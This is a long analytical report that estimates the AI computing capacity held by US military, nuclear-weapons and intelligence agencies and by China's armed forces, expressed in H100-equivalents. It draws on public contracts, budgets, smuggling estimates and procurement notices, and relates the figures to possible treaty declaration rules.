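*CENTCOM Launches Pilot to Assess AI Computing Power Needs* (Edwards, 2025) reports that Central Command, which directs US forces in the Middle East, had installed four H100s on its classified network to run CentGPT, a chatbot for analyzing documents. The chatbot had gained 900 users in six months. The command planned to buy 24 more H100s under an agreement with the Air Force Research Laboratory and Lambda, which rents out AI chips. Dan Leventry, the command's chief data officer, said the additional chips would give it more computing power than anyone else he was tracking on the department's classified networks.

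In March 2025, an official whose job was to find such capacity believed that 28 H100s would be the best on the department's secret networks. His remark makes it unlikely that the classified side of the modernization program had thousands of H100s available to the commands. However, he could easily have been unaware of a compartmented program, and he was talking about the Defense Department's networks, not the CIA's. He also expected commercial cloud companies to take over the work eventually.

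The Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, inaugurated a supercomputer with 72 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPUs and 36 CPUs on July 22, 2026. Military Times' *Military's largest supercomputer is now live at Navy base* (2026) calls it the Pentagon's most powerful.

Converting it to H100e takes a detour through Nvidia's marketing figures. Nvidia promised up to 2,200 exaflops (2,200 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second) from 110,000 Blackwell GPUs that it planned to install at a civil laboratory, or 20 × 10<sup>15</sup> per chip. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* points out that such a number almost certainly refers to very low precision. If it is 4-bit speed with the sparsity shortcut, halving it once for 8-bit arithmetic and again for sparsity gives 5 × 10<sup>15</sup>, or about 2.5 H100e. The Ultra version improves mainly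 on 4-bit work, so the same rate should do for Monterey:

72 × 2.5 = 180 H100e.

That is more AI capacity than any single HPCMP system has. But "most powerful" is true only for AI, because Blackwell Ultra has almost no 64-bit performance and Carpenter is far more powerful for conventional simulation. The record is also odd because MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, already had a cluster of 256 H100s that federal agencies could use in about 2024, according to OODA Loop's *Securing the Future*.

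The Monterey machine may not belong to the Navy. The Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS Launches First NVIDIA DGX GB300 AI Supercomputer in U.S. Military* (2026) explains that Nvidia donated it to the NPS Foundation, which installed it at the school. If the foundation kept ownership, an exemption for government-owned compute wouldn't cover the machine, but an exemption for military sites would. At 180 H100e, the machine is too small for anyone to argue over this, but a donor or contractor could use the same arrangement for a much larger cluster.

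### El Capitan

The weapons laboratories have some of the largest computers in the world. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the US nuclear stockpile, buys them because it has relied on simulation since the country stopped testing warheads. The largest is El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It has 11,136 nodes with four MI300A chips each, or 44,544 chips in total, according to Data Center Dynamics' *El Capitan named world's most powerful supercomputer* and Lockwood's notes on *El Capitan*.

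The MI300A combines ordinary processor cores and a GPU in one package. Its peak 8-bit speed is about 1 percent below the H100's, so the conversion is simple:

44,544 × 0.99 ≈ 44,100 H100e.

Pilz and colleagues estimated that El Capitan had 22 percent of the performance of Colossus in March 2025, equivalent to 44,000 of Colossus's 200,000 chips. The match with the earlier calculation confirms the chip count and the arithmetic, though both calculations use peak speeds.

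El Capitan is below the frontier-scale line of 100,000 H100e and would take about 11 months to complete a training run of Grok 4's size. In AI arithmetic, it has gone from 22 percent of the largest private machine to 4 percent, only because xAI built a bigger one. It still ranked second in the world in the November 2026 Top500 list, which measures 64-bit speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026).

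El Capitan's peak power demand is 34.8 megawatts, according to Lockwood, which is less than 4 percent of Colossus 2's IT power. It provides nearly 1,270 H100e per megawatt, about the same as the most efficient commercial sites, so it is a good guide to how little electricity a serious military cluster needs.

All these numbers are public, even though El Capitan runs nuclear weapons simulations and other classified work. The laboratory has disclosed where the machine is, who owns it, what chips it uses and how many, while the programs and data are secret. For its largest known weapons computer, the United States has therefore already disclosed most of what a treaty on declarations would require.

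Livermore also has Tuolumne, a smaller machine with the same type of chip. It scored 208 petaflops on the Top500 benchmark in November 2024, when El Capitan scored 1,742. If both machines scored the same per chip, Tuolumne would have about 5,300 MI300As. Smaller machines tend to get closer to their peak on this test, so the real number is probably a bit lower, and 5,000 H100e is a fair estimate.

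### Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico currently runs its classified simulations on Crossroads, a major weapons computer. Crossroads uses conventional processors, so it adds practically nothing to the count of AI compute.

The laboratory's AI capacity is in Venado, which has Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, each of which pairs a CPU with a GPU of the H100's generation. The commonly quoted count is about 2,560 chips, or roughly 2,500 H100e, but the laboratory's and Nvidia's 2026 announcements confirm only the type of chip. This is one of the less certain figures here, though an error of even a thousand chips would change the total for the weapons laboratories by only 2 percent.

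Two larger machines, Mission and Vision, are on the way. Nvidia describes Mission as the replacement for Crossroads in classified national-security work, and Vision as a machine for open research in fields such as materials, energy and medicine. Both will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell. Nvidia expects both to be operational in 2027, while NNSA (2026) expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028.

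Neither agency nor supplier has published the number of GPUs, except for Starlight, the first part of Mission. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) describes Starlight as two racks, due later in 2026. Each rack has 72 Rubin GPUs, for a total of 144. The laboratory expects each GPU to deliver over 12 times the AI performance of a GPU in Venado, which would make Starlight about 1,700 H100e. But the comparison probably sets 4-bit speed on the new chip against 8-bit speed on the old one. If so, the H100e figure would be about half as large, so a range of 900 to 1,700 is safer.

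The rest has to be estimated from the budget. Mission and Vision fall under a $370 million program, according to *DOE Partners with NVIDIA, HPE & Oracle to Build AI-Powered Supercomputers* (Jamison, 2025). At $30,000 to $50,000 per H100e, that buys 7,000 to 12,000. Los Alamos may not need a new building, and if the money only has to cover servers and networks, it would buy about 17,000. These prices are based on older chips. If Rubin does twice as much arithmetic per dollar, which is only an assumption, the upper figure becomes 33,000. But part of the money will go to ordinary processors, which lowers the estimates. Nvidia lists 2,300 of them for Mission alone. On any of these assumptions, the two machines together will be smaller than El Capitan.

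| Machine | Accelerators | H100e | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPCMP systems | 2,060 of many types | 570 | Inventory of 2024–2025, partly upcoming then |
| Central Command | 4 H100s, 24 more planned | 28 | March 2025 |
| Naval Postgraduate School | 72 Blackwell Ultra | 180 | Running since July 2026 |
| El Capitan | 44,544 MI300A | 44,100 | Running |
| Tuolumne | About 5,000 MI300A | 5,000 | Running |
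| Venado | About 2,560 Grace Hopper | 2,500 | Running |
| **Total** | | **about 52,000** | |
| Mission and Vision, including Starlight | Not published | 7,000–33,000 | First racks due late 2026, the rest 2027–2028 |

With Mission and Vision, the total would reach 59,000 to 85,000 H100e by 2028. The total excludes the weapons laboratories' smaller and older systems and any classified machines in the modernization program.

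### Where the military part of the Energy Department ends

El Capitan makes up 84 percent of the total. Whether it counts as military depends on the definition. It serves the nuclear arsenal, which seems like a military purpose, but it belongs to the Department of Energy, a civilian department that also runs laboratories for physics, climate science and medicine. Those laboratories have large AI machines of their own and plan much larger ones.

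Oak Ridge, the home of Summit, now has a supercomputer called Lux. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) calculates that Lux has about 4,030 of AMD's MI355X chips, with a combined peak of 20 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic. That is about 10,000 H100e. Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne, older machines that rank below El Capitan on the Top500 list, would probably add tens of thousands more H100e.

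The Energy Department plans much larger machines at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. In October 2025 it announced Solstice, with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, and Equinox, with 10,000. At 2.5 H100e per chip, they would have 250,000 and 25,000 H100e. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* describes Solstice as a 200-megawatt system, which implies a lower figure of 160,000 to 240,000 H100e, at 800 to 1,200 per megawatt. By either estimate, Solstice would be well over the frontier-scale line and several times larger than all the machines in the table combined.

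Equinox doesn't exist yet. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* said construction would begin immediately and the system would arrive in 2026. Argonne National Laboratory's undated *Next-Generation AI Systems* describes Equinox and a second machine as "in the planning stages".

In July 2026, Argonne asked companies how to build and pay for a national AI supercomputing center on its grounds. The center would have about 100,000 GPUs' worth of computing, with Nvidia as an anchor partner (Smith 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). It has the same size, site and supplier as Solstice, so it may well be the same project in a new form, though that isn't confirmed. Argonne wants private investors to put up at least $6 billion in the first 18 months. At the working rates, $6 billion would buy 120,000 to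 200,000 H100e.

If an infrastructure company pays for Solstice and keeps the title, the machine would be a commercial cluster on federal land. An exemption for government-owned compute might then not cover it, while an exemption for Energy Department sites would. Lux's ownership is already somewhat ambiguous, because AMD paid for part of the machine under what Oak Ridge calls a co-investment model. Half of Lux's annual capacity goes to the Genesis Mission, the government's AI-for-science program, and the rest is for sale, according to TechRadar.

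The stated uses of these machines include fusion plants, river forecasts and new alloys, which is a good reason to leave them out of any military count. Their sponsors also cite security. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The next evolution in leadership-class artificial intelligence supercomputing systems* lists stronger national security among the purposes of Lux and of Discovery, a successor to Frontier due in 2028. Argonne expects its systems to speed up discoveries in "science, energy and security". The Genesis Mission is meant to connect all 17 national laboratories, civil and nuclear, through one platform, and NNSA's administrator has presented Mission and Vision as part of the same effort. A government could cite such statements to call Solstice a national-security machine.

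The weapons laboratories also do both military and civilian work. NNSA will own the Vision supercomputer at Los Alamos, but much of the machine's work will be ordinary science. An exemption for everything NNSA owns would cover Vision, but one limited to weapons work might not.

The total depends far more on which machines are included than on any error in the chip counts. The Defense Department alone owns just under 800 H100e. Adding the weapons laboratories brings the total to about 52,000. If Lux counts too, it is 62,000. If Mission, Vision, Equinox and Solstice all go ahead at the announced scale and all count as national-security machines, the total is between 344,000 and 370,000, with more than two-thirds of that from Solstice.

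### The claim that no military cluster has 20,000 GPUs

In *Securing the Future*, Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, argued that the US government needed clusters of at least 20,000 GPUs and had none. He added that, from public information, neither the Defense Department nor the intelligence agencies seemed to operate clusters of any significant size. The article is undated, but it refers to the launch of Colossus "in September" and to Meta's plans for the end of 2024, so he must have written it late that year.

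For the government as a whole, the claim was wrong or about to become wrong. Summit had 27,648 GPUs until it was retired in November 2024, and El Capitan entered the Top500 list that month with more than 44,000. Gourley mentioned that the Energy Department had some noteworthy clusters and that other agencies had little access to them. He was also arguing for spending about $16 billion on government clusters, so he had a reason to describe the existing ones as inadequate.

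Later evidence supports Gourley on the Defense Department. Leventry's remark about 28 H100s is from March 2025. In July 2026, the machine that Military Times called the Pentagon's most powerful had 72 GPUs, less than 1 percent of Gourley's threshold. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the department is now asking Congress for $29.5 billion for what an official described as foundational, government-owned AI infrastructure. That description would be strange if the department already had a cluster that met Gourley's threshold.

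The claim is much weaker for the intelligence agencies, as Gourley himself acknowledged. They don't publish inventories, and a cluster of 20,000 H100e isn't hard to hide. It would cost $0.6–1 billion and need 17 to 25 megawatts of IT power, less than El Capitan uses. With Blackwell chips it would take only 8,000 GPUs, or about 111 racks like the one in Monterey. A frontier-scale cluster would need five times the power, cost five times as much and be harder to hide, but an agency could have a cloud company run the machines instead of building its own.

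## US intelligence agencies and the classified commercial cloud

US intelligence agencies rent most of the AI compute they use for secret work. This is reserved compute, supplied mainly by Amazon. Neither the agencies nor the companies publish a chip count, and the most informative public evidence of how much capacity there is comes from a newspaper report of a shortage.

### A separate set of data centers

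US intelligence agencies run their classified AI models mainly on networks of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, according to a May 2026 New York Times article that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*. The data centers behind those networks are physically separate from the commercial ones, follow stricter security rules and never connect to the public internet.

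This separation makes capacity much less flexible. If a bank stops using a thousand GPUs in an ordinary Amazon data center, Amazon can rent them to a game studio the same day, but not to the CIA for top-secret work, because they aren't in a classified data center. Amazon's millions of H100e are therefore little help to an agency that runs out of chips on a classified network.

Classified computing is itself divided by security level, and an idle chip at one level generally can't be used for work at another. Oracle has ten cloud regions dedicated to the US government and its customers (Oracle, 2026). They are approved for different levels of data, from unclassified through secret and top secret to special access programs, which only people on a named list may see. Oracle doesn't say how many of the ten regions are classified or how many accelerators they hold.

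Adding chips to a classified site is slow, and Nvidia's recent products have made it harder. The Grace Blackwell superchip, which combines a processor with two Blackwell GPUs, needs a lot of electricity and a special liquid cooling system. A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs provides about 180 H100e of compute, and at the density of xAI's Colossus 2 it would draw about 150 kilowatts, as much as a hundred or more American homes. A secure hall built for air-cooled servers can't hold many of these racks without new pipes and a new power supply.

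### The contracts and who owns the chips

Amazon's lead dates from 2013, when the CIA hired it to build a private cloud for the intelligence agencies, reportedly for $600 million over ten years. In 2020 the CIA set up a successor, Commercial Cloud Enterprise, under which Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM compete for orders for up to 15 years. In December 2022 the Defense Department signed a similar contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, with the same companies except IBM. Its $9 billion ceiling has no known connection to the $9 billion request described below.

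Under all three contracts, agencies order computing, storage or software and pay for what they use, while the company owns the hardware. An exemption limited to government-owned compute would therefore not cover the classified cloud.

The contract values are a poor guide to the number of chips. If the Defense Department spent its whole $9 billion ceiling evenly over the contract's five and a half years, all of it on GPUs at commercial rental prices, it could keep about 90,000 H100s running. But the contract also covers databases, storage and office software, and the department may spend less than the ceiling, so the true number could be a hundredth of that.

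### The secret request for $9 billion

Current and former officials told the Times that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the intelligence agencies. Part of the money was for data centers that could support Grace Blackwell chips. Congress still had to approve the request. Meanwhile, the administration was moving $800 million from other purposes to get computing capacity faster.

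The officials said the problem arose because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies hadn't budgeted enough for facilities that could house the current chips, and because new AI models needed more computing power than many experts had expected a year or two before. As a result, the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies on classified networks had trouble testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT, which need the Nvidia superchip.

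The officials described two ways around the shortage. One was to run some work on unclassified networks, which use the same commercial data centers as everyone else, at the risk of exposing secrets. The other was to use Anthropic's Mythos model, which runs more efficiently on the new chips but can also run on the previous generation. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain threat after a dispute over military use of its models. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, nevertheless authorized the NSA to keep using Mythos, and the government was finalizing a classified contract for it.

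Nearly all of this comes from unnamed officials, including the $9 billion, the $800 million, Wiles's decision and the claim that the agencies couldn't run the newest models. The only former insider quoted by name, former NSA chief data scientist Vinh Nguyen, said the agencies needed the best chips and models but gave no figures. Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic, the CIA and the NSA declined to comment. Steven Cheung, a White House spokesman, complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims" but didn't deny any particular number.

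The officials may also have had a motive to tell a newspaper that intelligence agencies are short of chips, since reports of a shortage could help persuade Congress to approve $9 billion. The shortage may still be real, but the possible motive is a reason to trust the general picture more than the details.

### What the money would buy

At the working range of $30,000 to $50,000 per H100e,

$9 billion ÷ $50,000 = 180,000 H100e, and $9 billion ÷ $30,000 = 300,000 H100e.

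That assumes complete new data centers. The result changes if the agencies already have suitable halls, or if they rent.

| How the agencies spend the money | $800 million | $9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| New data centers with chips | 16,000–27,000 H100e | 180,000–300,000 H100e |
| Servers and networks only, in existing halls | 36,000 H100e | 405,000 H100e |
| One year's rental at commercial prices | 42,000–48,000 H100e | 470,000–540,000 H100e |

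The first row fits the report best, since the agencies lack suitable data halls. Its estimate may still be too high, because guarded buildings and cleared staff cost extra, and nobody has published how much extra. If secure capacity cost twice as much as ordinary capacity, $9 billion would buy 90,000 to 150,000 H100e.

Even so, the request would buy two to six times as much compute as the publicly known machines of the Defense Department and the nuclear weapons laboratories, which total about 52,000 H100e. A single site with 180,000 H100e would be well above the frontier-scale line of 100,000, though the agencies may well spread the chips over several sites and classification levels. The purchase would fill 1,000 to 1,700 racks of 72 GPUs and need 150 to 375 megawatts of IT power, which is difficult to hide from satellites or the local electric utility. It would equal only about five days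 of the hyperscalers' capital spending in early 2026.

It isn't clear who would own the chips. The officials spoke of acquiring them, but also of Amazon Web Services and other providers building the data centers. If the government pays for chips inside Amazon's buildings, whether they count as owned or reserved compute will depend on the contract, which will probably be secret.

### What Congress has done since

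By mid-November 2026, Congress had not enacted any law that could include the $9 billion. Funding such a purchase normally requires both an intelligence authorization act, which sets policy and limits, and an appropriations act, which provides the money.

The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its authorization bill 14 to 3 on May 20. The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a title on AI, with eleven sections on matters such as labeling AI output, limiting AI's risks in targeting, and sharing threat information with AI companies. None is about buying chips. The funding amounts are in a classified schedule that has the force of law.

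The House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its version of the intelligence bill on July 20 and announced that it was "significantly increasing funding" for the use of frontier AI models in intelligence and cyber work. This is the closest thing to public confirmation that Congress is responding to the shortage. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) notes that the bill's unclassified text gives no details of the funding. The money could pay for chips or for software licenses.

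The appropriations are further behind. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026) reports that the committee approved the House defense bill 34 to 27 on June 24. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summarizes the Senate's bill, which would provide nearly $1.1 trillion for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies together. The committee released that bill only on November 16, and The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) describes it as a proposal, not enacted funding. A stopgap law funds the government until December 11. Such laws mostly continue the previous year's spending, so they are poorly suited to starting a $9 billion project.

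The $9 billion could also be part of a larger request. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration wants $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure through a separate budget procedure called reconciliation. If that sum includes the intelligence agencies' chips, adding the two figures would count the chips twice.

By contrast, the administration is taking the $800 million from money Congress had already granted, so that money could have produced new capacity by now, though no public source confirms that it has.

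### How much a shortage proves

The reported shortage is good evidence against a large secret stock of Blackwell chips in spring 2026. If the CIA had had 100,000 H100e of Blackwell chips on a classified network, its staff could have run the newest ChatGPT there, and the White House would have had less reason to seek emergency funding.

The evidence is weaker for the NSA. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon didn't cover the NSA, so the agency would have needed a separate agreement to use ChatGPT no matter how many Blackwell chips it had. Wiles's decision on Mythos is better evidence, because the officials explicitly presented it as a way to work around the chip shortage.

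The shortage also concerns only one generation of one company's chips. An agency with 40,000 H100s and no Grace Blackwells would fit the officials' description but still have 40,000 H100e. The NSA's use of Mythos suggests that it has access to some older accelerators, but it is impossible to tell how many, since a few servers can run a model for a small group of analysts. Amazon's classified data centers could also contain its own Trainium chips, which wouldn't help agencies run software written for Nvidia chips.

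The officials may also not have known about a machine in a closed program. Federal News Network reports that the House committee, in its bill, criticizes the "opaqueness" of intelligence budgets and calls the amount of money missing from the documents sent to Congress "significant". The committee also says that only one intelligence agency has ever had a clean financial audit. An accelerator cluster costing several hundred million dollars could plausibly go unnoticed in such accounts. Hiding a $5 billion cluster would be much harder, because the whole National Intelligence Program received $78.1 billion in fiscal 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*.

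The $800 million buys roughly 16,000 to 27,000 H100e, and the administration thought this worth taking money from other programs. That would make little sense if the agencies already had several hundred thousand usable H100e. So the classified cloud probably held tens of thousands of H100e at most in the spring of 2026, and perhaps far fewer. This is an inference from officials' behavior, and a single undisclosed contract could prove it wrong.

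### The Defense Department's bottleneck

Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, spoke on the record, unlike the officials in the Times report. "Compute is a bottleneck," he told a conference in May 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute 'bottleneck' that could hinder AI proliferation*. He said the department was looking for more capacity at every classification level and that running out was the only worry that kept him awake at night.

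Stanley also gave a figure that makes it possible to check how much compute was involved. During the war with Iran, he said, the department's AI agents had processed 894 million tokens a day (a token is a word or a piece of one). A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token. Suppose the model uses 100 billion parameters at a time and each H100 achieves a tenth of its 16-bit peak, both of which are assumptions. The number of chips is then

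(894 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) ÷ (10<sup>14</sup> × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 21 H100s.

With a model ten times larger and all the work squeezed into eight hours a day, it would take about 600. This is tiny compared with commercial clusters. Either the department had other, much heavier AI work, or its usable stock was so small that a load of this size mattered. The second explanation would fit the official's remark about Central Command's 28 H100s a year earlier.

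Stanley, like the unnamed officials, had a budget to defend. On May 14 he told a House subcommittee that significant investment would be required. He also wrote in his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) that the department no longer wanted to wait three to five years for new infrastructure, and that it would use industry's existing capacity while it built its own centers. Nvidia typically releases a new chip every year, so a secure data hall designed around the current one could be several generations out of date when it opens. Until its own centers are ready, the department will depend on reserved and shared compute.

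### The agreements of May 1

On May 1, 2026, the Defense Department announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI products on its classified networks. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup that makes open models. An eighth company, Oracle, announced its own agreement the same day.

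Four of the eight companies, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, run large clouds that government agencies already use. OpenAI and Reflection mainly supply models, which have to run on somebody's hardware. The agreements therefore shouldn't be counted as eight new sources of chips, and none of the announcements gives a number of accelerators. If anything, the agreements make the shortage worse, because they bring more and larger models onto networks whose capacity hasn't grown to match.

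The agreements may also cover different networks from the ones the CIA and NSA complained about. Martin describes the networks in the agreements as approved for data up to the secret level, while the Times report dealt with top-secret espionage. Adding GPUs to a secret-level network would not help analysts who work with top-secret intercepts.

The agreements raise the same question for a declaration regime as the Stargate site in Abilene, because one company's model may run on another company's chips. But a rule based on the site would be fairly easy to apply here, since the classified building is separate and an inspector can identify its boundary.

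### What the NSA may own outright

The NSA is the agency most likely to have large computers of its own. It has used machines to break codes since its founding in 1952, and it runs large data centers at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, and in Bluffdale, Utah. Neither site has a public inventory, so any estimate has to start from contracts and electricity use.

The best-known recent contract is for reserved compute. Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced in September 2021 that it would provide the NSA with high-performance computing for $2 billion over ten years. The company owns the equipment, and the agency pays to use it. At commercial rental prices, $200 million a year would pay for 10,000 to 12,000 H100s at any one time. The real number is probably well below that, because the company said the machines would process large volumes of data as well as run AI, which requires a lot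 of storage and ordinary processors.

Electricity gives a ceiling for owned machines. Press reports from the time of construction put the Utah center's demand at 65 megawatts. This is a design figure more than ten years old, not a meter reading, and it appears to include cooling. Dividing by 1.2 to 1.4 to remove the cooling leaves 46 to 54 megawatts for the computers. At 800 to 1,200 H100e per megawatt,

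46 × 800 ≈ 37,000 H100e, and 54 × 1,200 ≈ 65,000 H100e.

The Utah center could therefore hold about 1 to 1.5 times as much AI compute as El Capitan if the NSA replaced everything now in it with the latest chips. The servers and networks alone would cost roughly $0.8–1.4 billion. Press reports put the design load of a newer computing center at Fort Meade at about 60 megawatts, similar to Utah's. If the NSA converted both sites completely, they could hold at most 71,000 to 125,000 H100e, split between two places about 3,000 km apart. Neither site alone would reach the frontier-scale line.

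The actual figure must be much lower. The NSA built the Utah center largely to store and sort intercepted data, and disks use electricity without doing any AI arithmetic. The agency's codebreaking machines may not count as AI compute either. Guessing an encryption key means applying the same exact scrambling steps to one candidate after another. A single wrong bit spoils the result, and the task doesn't need the imprecise multiplication that AI chips are built for. A chip designed only for those steps can leave out nearly everything that makes an AI accelerator useful and fit many more copies of the circuit it needs.

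In an extreme example from 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a computer with about 1,850 custom chips that tested some 90 billion keys per second. It took 56 hours to break a message encrypted with DES, then a US government standard. The machine couldn't have trained a neural network of any size, so its rating in H100e would be zero. Bitcoin mining chips are a modern equivalent. They consume gigawatts worldwide and are useless for AI. If the NSA has filled a hall with chips like these, its electricity bill would look like an AI cluster's.

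Other codebreaking methods do run on general-purpose hardware, and GPUs are good at some of them, so the agency very likely owns a fair number of GPUs. If a tenth of the power at the two sites went to modern AI accelerators, the NSA would own about 7,000 to 12,500 H100e. The tenth is a guess, but the chip shortage of 2026 makes it unlikely that Blackwell chips use a much larger share. The agency could still have many older GPUs that it bought for codebreaking and could switch to AI.

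## China's armed forces and security services

No public count exists of the AI chips that China's armed forces, police and intelligence agencies control. China's nuclear weapons laboratory doesn't publish its machines' specifications the way Livermore does for El Capitan, and no Chinese official has complained to a newspaper about a shortage. But outsiders can estimate how much AI compute China has altogether, and the military can't have more than that. Purchase notices and a few facts about state supercomputers give some idea of the military's share. The estimate of the national total is probably right to within a factor of two, but defensible assumptions about the military's share lead to results that differ by a factor of 20.

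### The ceiling

According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies owned about 1.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute. About 400,000 H100e of this was Nvidia hardware they bought through official channels, and most of the rest was Huawei's Ascend chips.

That figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts at 660,000 H100e. It also excludes chips from Chinese companies other than Huawei. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the sales of nine of these companies, led by Alibaba's chip company T-Head with an estimated 470,000 chips. The total for all nine is only about 204,000 H100e because most of their chips are weak.

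| Compute available to China, end of 2025 | H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips sold openly | 1.1 million | |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 0.66 million | 0.29–1.6 million |
| Chips from nine smaller Chinese makers | 0.2 million | |
| **Total inside China** | **about 2 million** | **1.6–2.9 million** |
| Rented in other countries | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.8 million |

The range for the total reflects only the uncertainty about smuggling, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

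Other estimates come out close to 2 million. ChinaTalk's own figures for chips inside China add up to 1.8 million H100e, though it took many of them from Epoch AI. Epoch AI has since tried a different method, based on customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. Ten percent of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 is again 2 million. (If the share also holds for the 31 million sold by mid-2026, the ceiling has already risen to about 3 million.)

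There may be an official figure for China's AI compute. A reader who commented on ChinaTalk's article pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put it at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. Chinese statistics on AI compute usually count 16-bit operations. If this one does too, the figure is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s.

The estimate of compute rented abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia, is the least certain in the table, but this compute probably matters little for the armed forces. A Chinese company can train a chatbot in an American-owned data center in Malaysia, but an intelligence agency that sent secret data there would risk the owner copying the data or switching off the machines. A front company could still rent capacity for less sensitive work. The 2 million H100e inside China is a better upper bound on military use, though a loose one, because it includes the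 chips of every internet company, bank and university in the country.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, though that figure depends mostly on an estimate of how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It began with the cases that prosecutors and journalists had made public, which involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90 percent of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware through a front company. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The allegations are mostly unproven, and some of the missing chips may have gone somewhere other than China.

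Epoch AI then assumed that the public cases cover about a quarter of all smuggling, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 percent. It based this assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are only loosely comparable to smuggling. After discounting doubtful allegations, it arrived at a median estimate of 530,000 H100e smuggled.

The second method multiplies the number of dealers on the Chinese black market (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each one sells in a year (204 to 12,000), which gives about 700,000 H100e. Combining both methods gave the published figure of 660,000. ChinaTalk's estimate is lower, at 452,000.

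These estimates agree, but they are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025). CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for chips under export controls. The sellers' claimed stock suggested about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and likely unreliable. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap with Malaysia alone would buy about 180,000 H100e.

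Hardly any of this evidence shows who ultimately uses the chips. One of the few buyers that Epoch AI mentions is a Chinese electrical appliance maker that placed a $120 million order. Reuters reported in March 2026 that Chinese universities with military links had bought Super Micro servers containing restricted AI chips, according to a Hoover Institution list of articles. But such universities also have physics students and hospital projects, so the servers may not be for military use.

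### What the procurement notices show

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), post notices online for many of their purchases. American researchers have collected thousands of these notices, which are the best direct evidence of the AI chips the PLA wants.

The largest study of chip purchases is *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. It covers more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 through 2025, over 540 of which name a specific accelerator. The A100 appears in 177 records, more than any other model. Another 70 name the A800 (a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China), 58 name the H100, and 17 name the H800 (the Chinese version of the H100). The buyers included the Rocket Force, the Air Force and the Cyberspace Force, and they kept requesting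 each model after the United States had banned its export to China. An earlier study, Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2024), also found no significant drop in the number of AI chips that PLA-linked entities acquired after the 2022 export controls.

WireScreen describes its records as evidence of acquisition, but some show only requests, and WireScreen also reports failed tenders and shortages among suppliers. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* is more careful, saying that PLA units "sought out" specific models 540 times.

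Most orders of known size are small. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe a PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 to research how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, with the help of language models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Another notice, from July 2025, was for a single server with Nvidia H20s. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where both work, has found hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware from 2023 to 2026. McFaul and Bresnick say their data don't allow them to assess the scale of the PLA's use of such chips.

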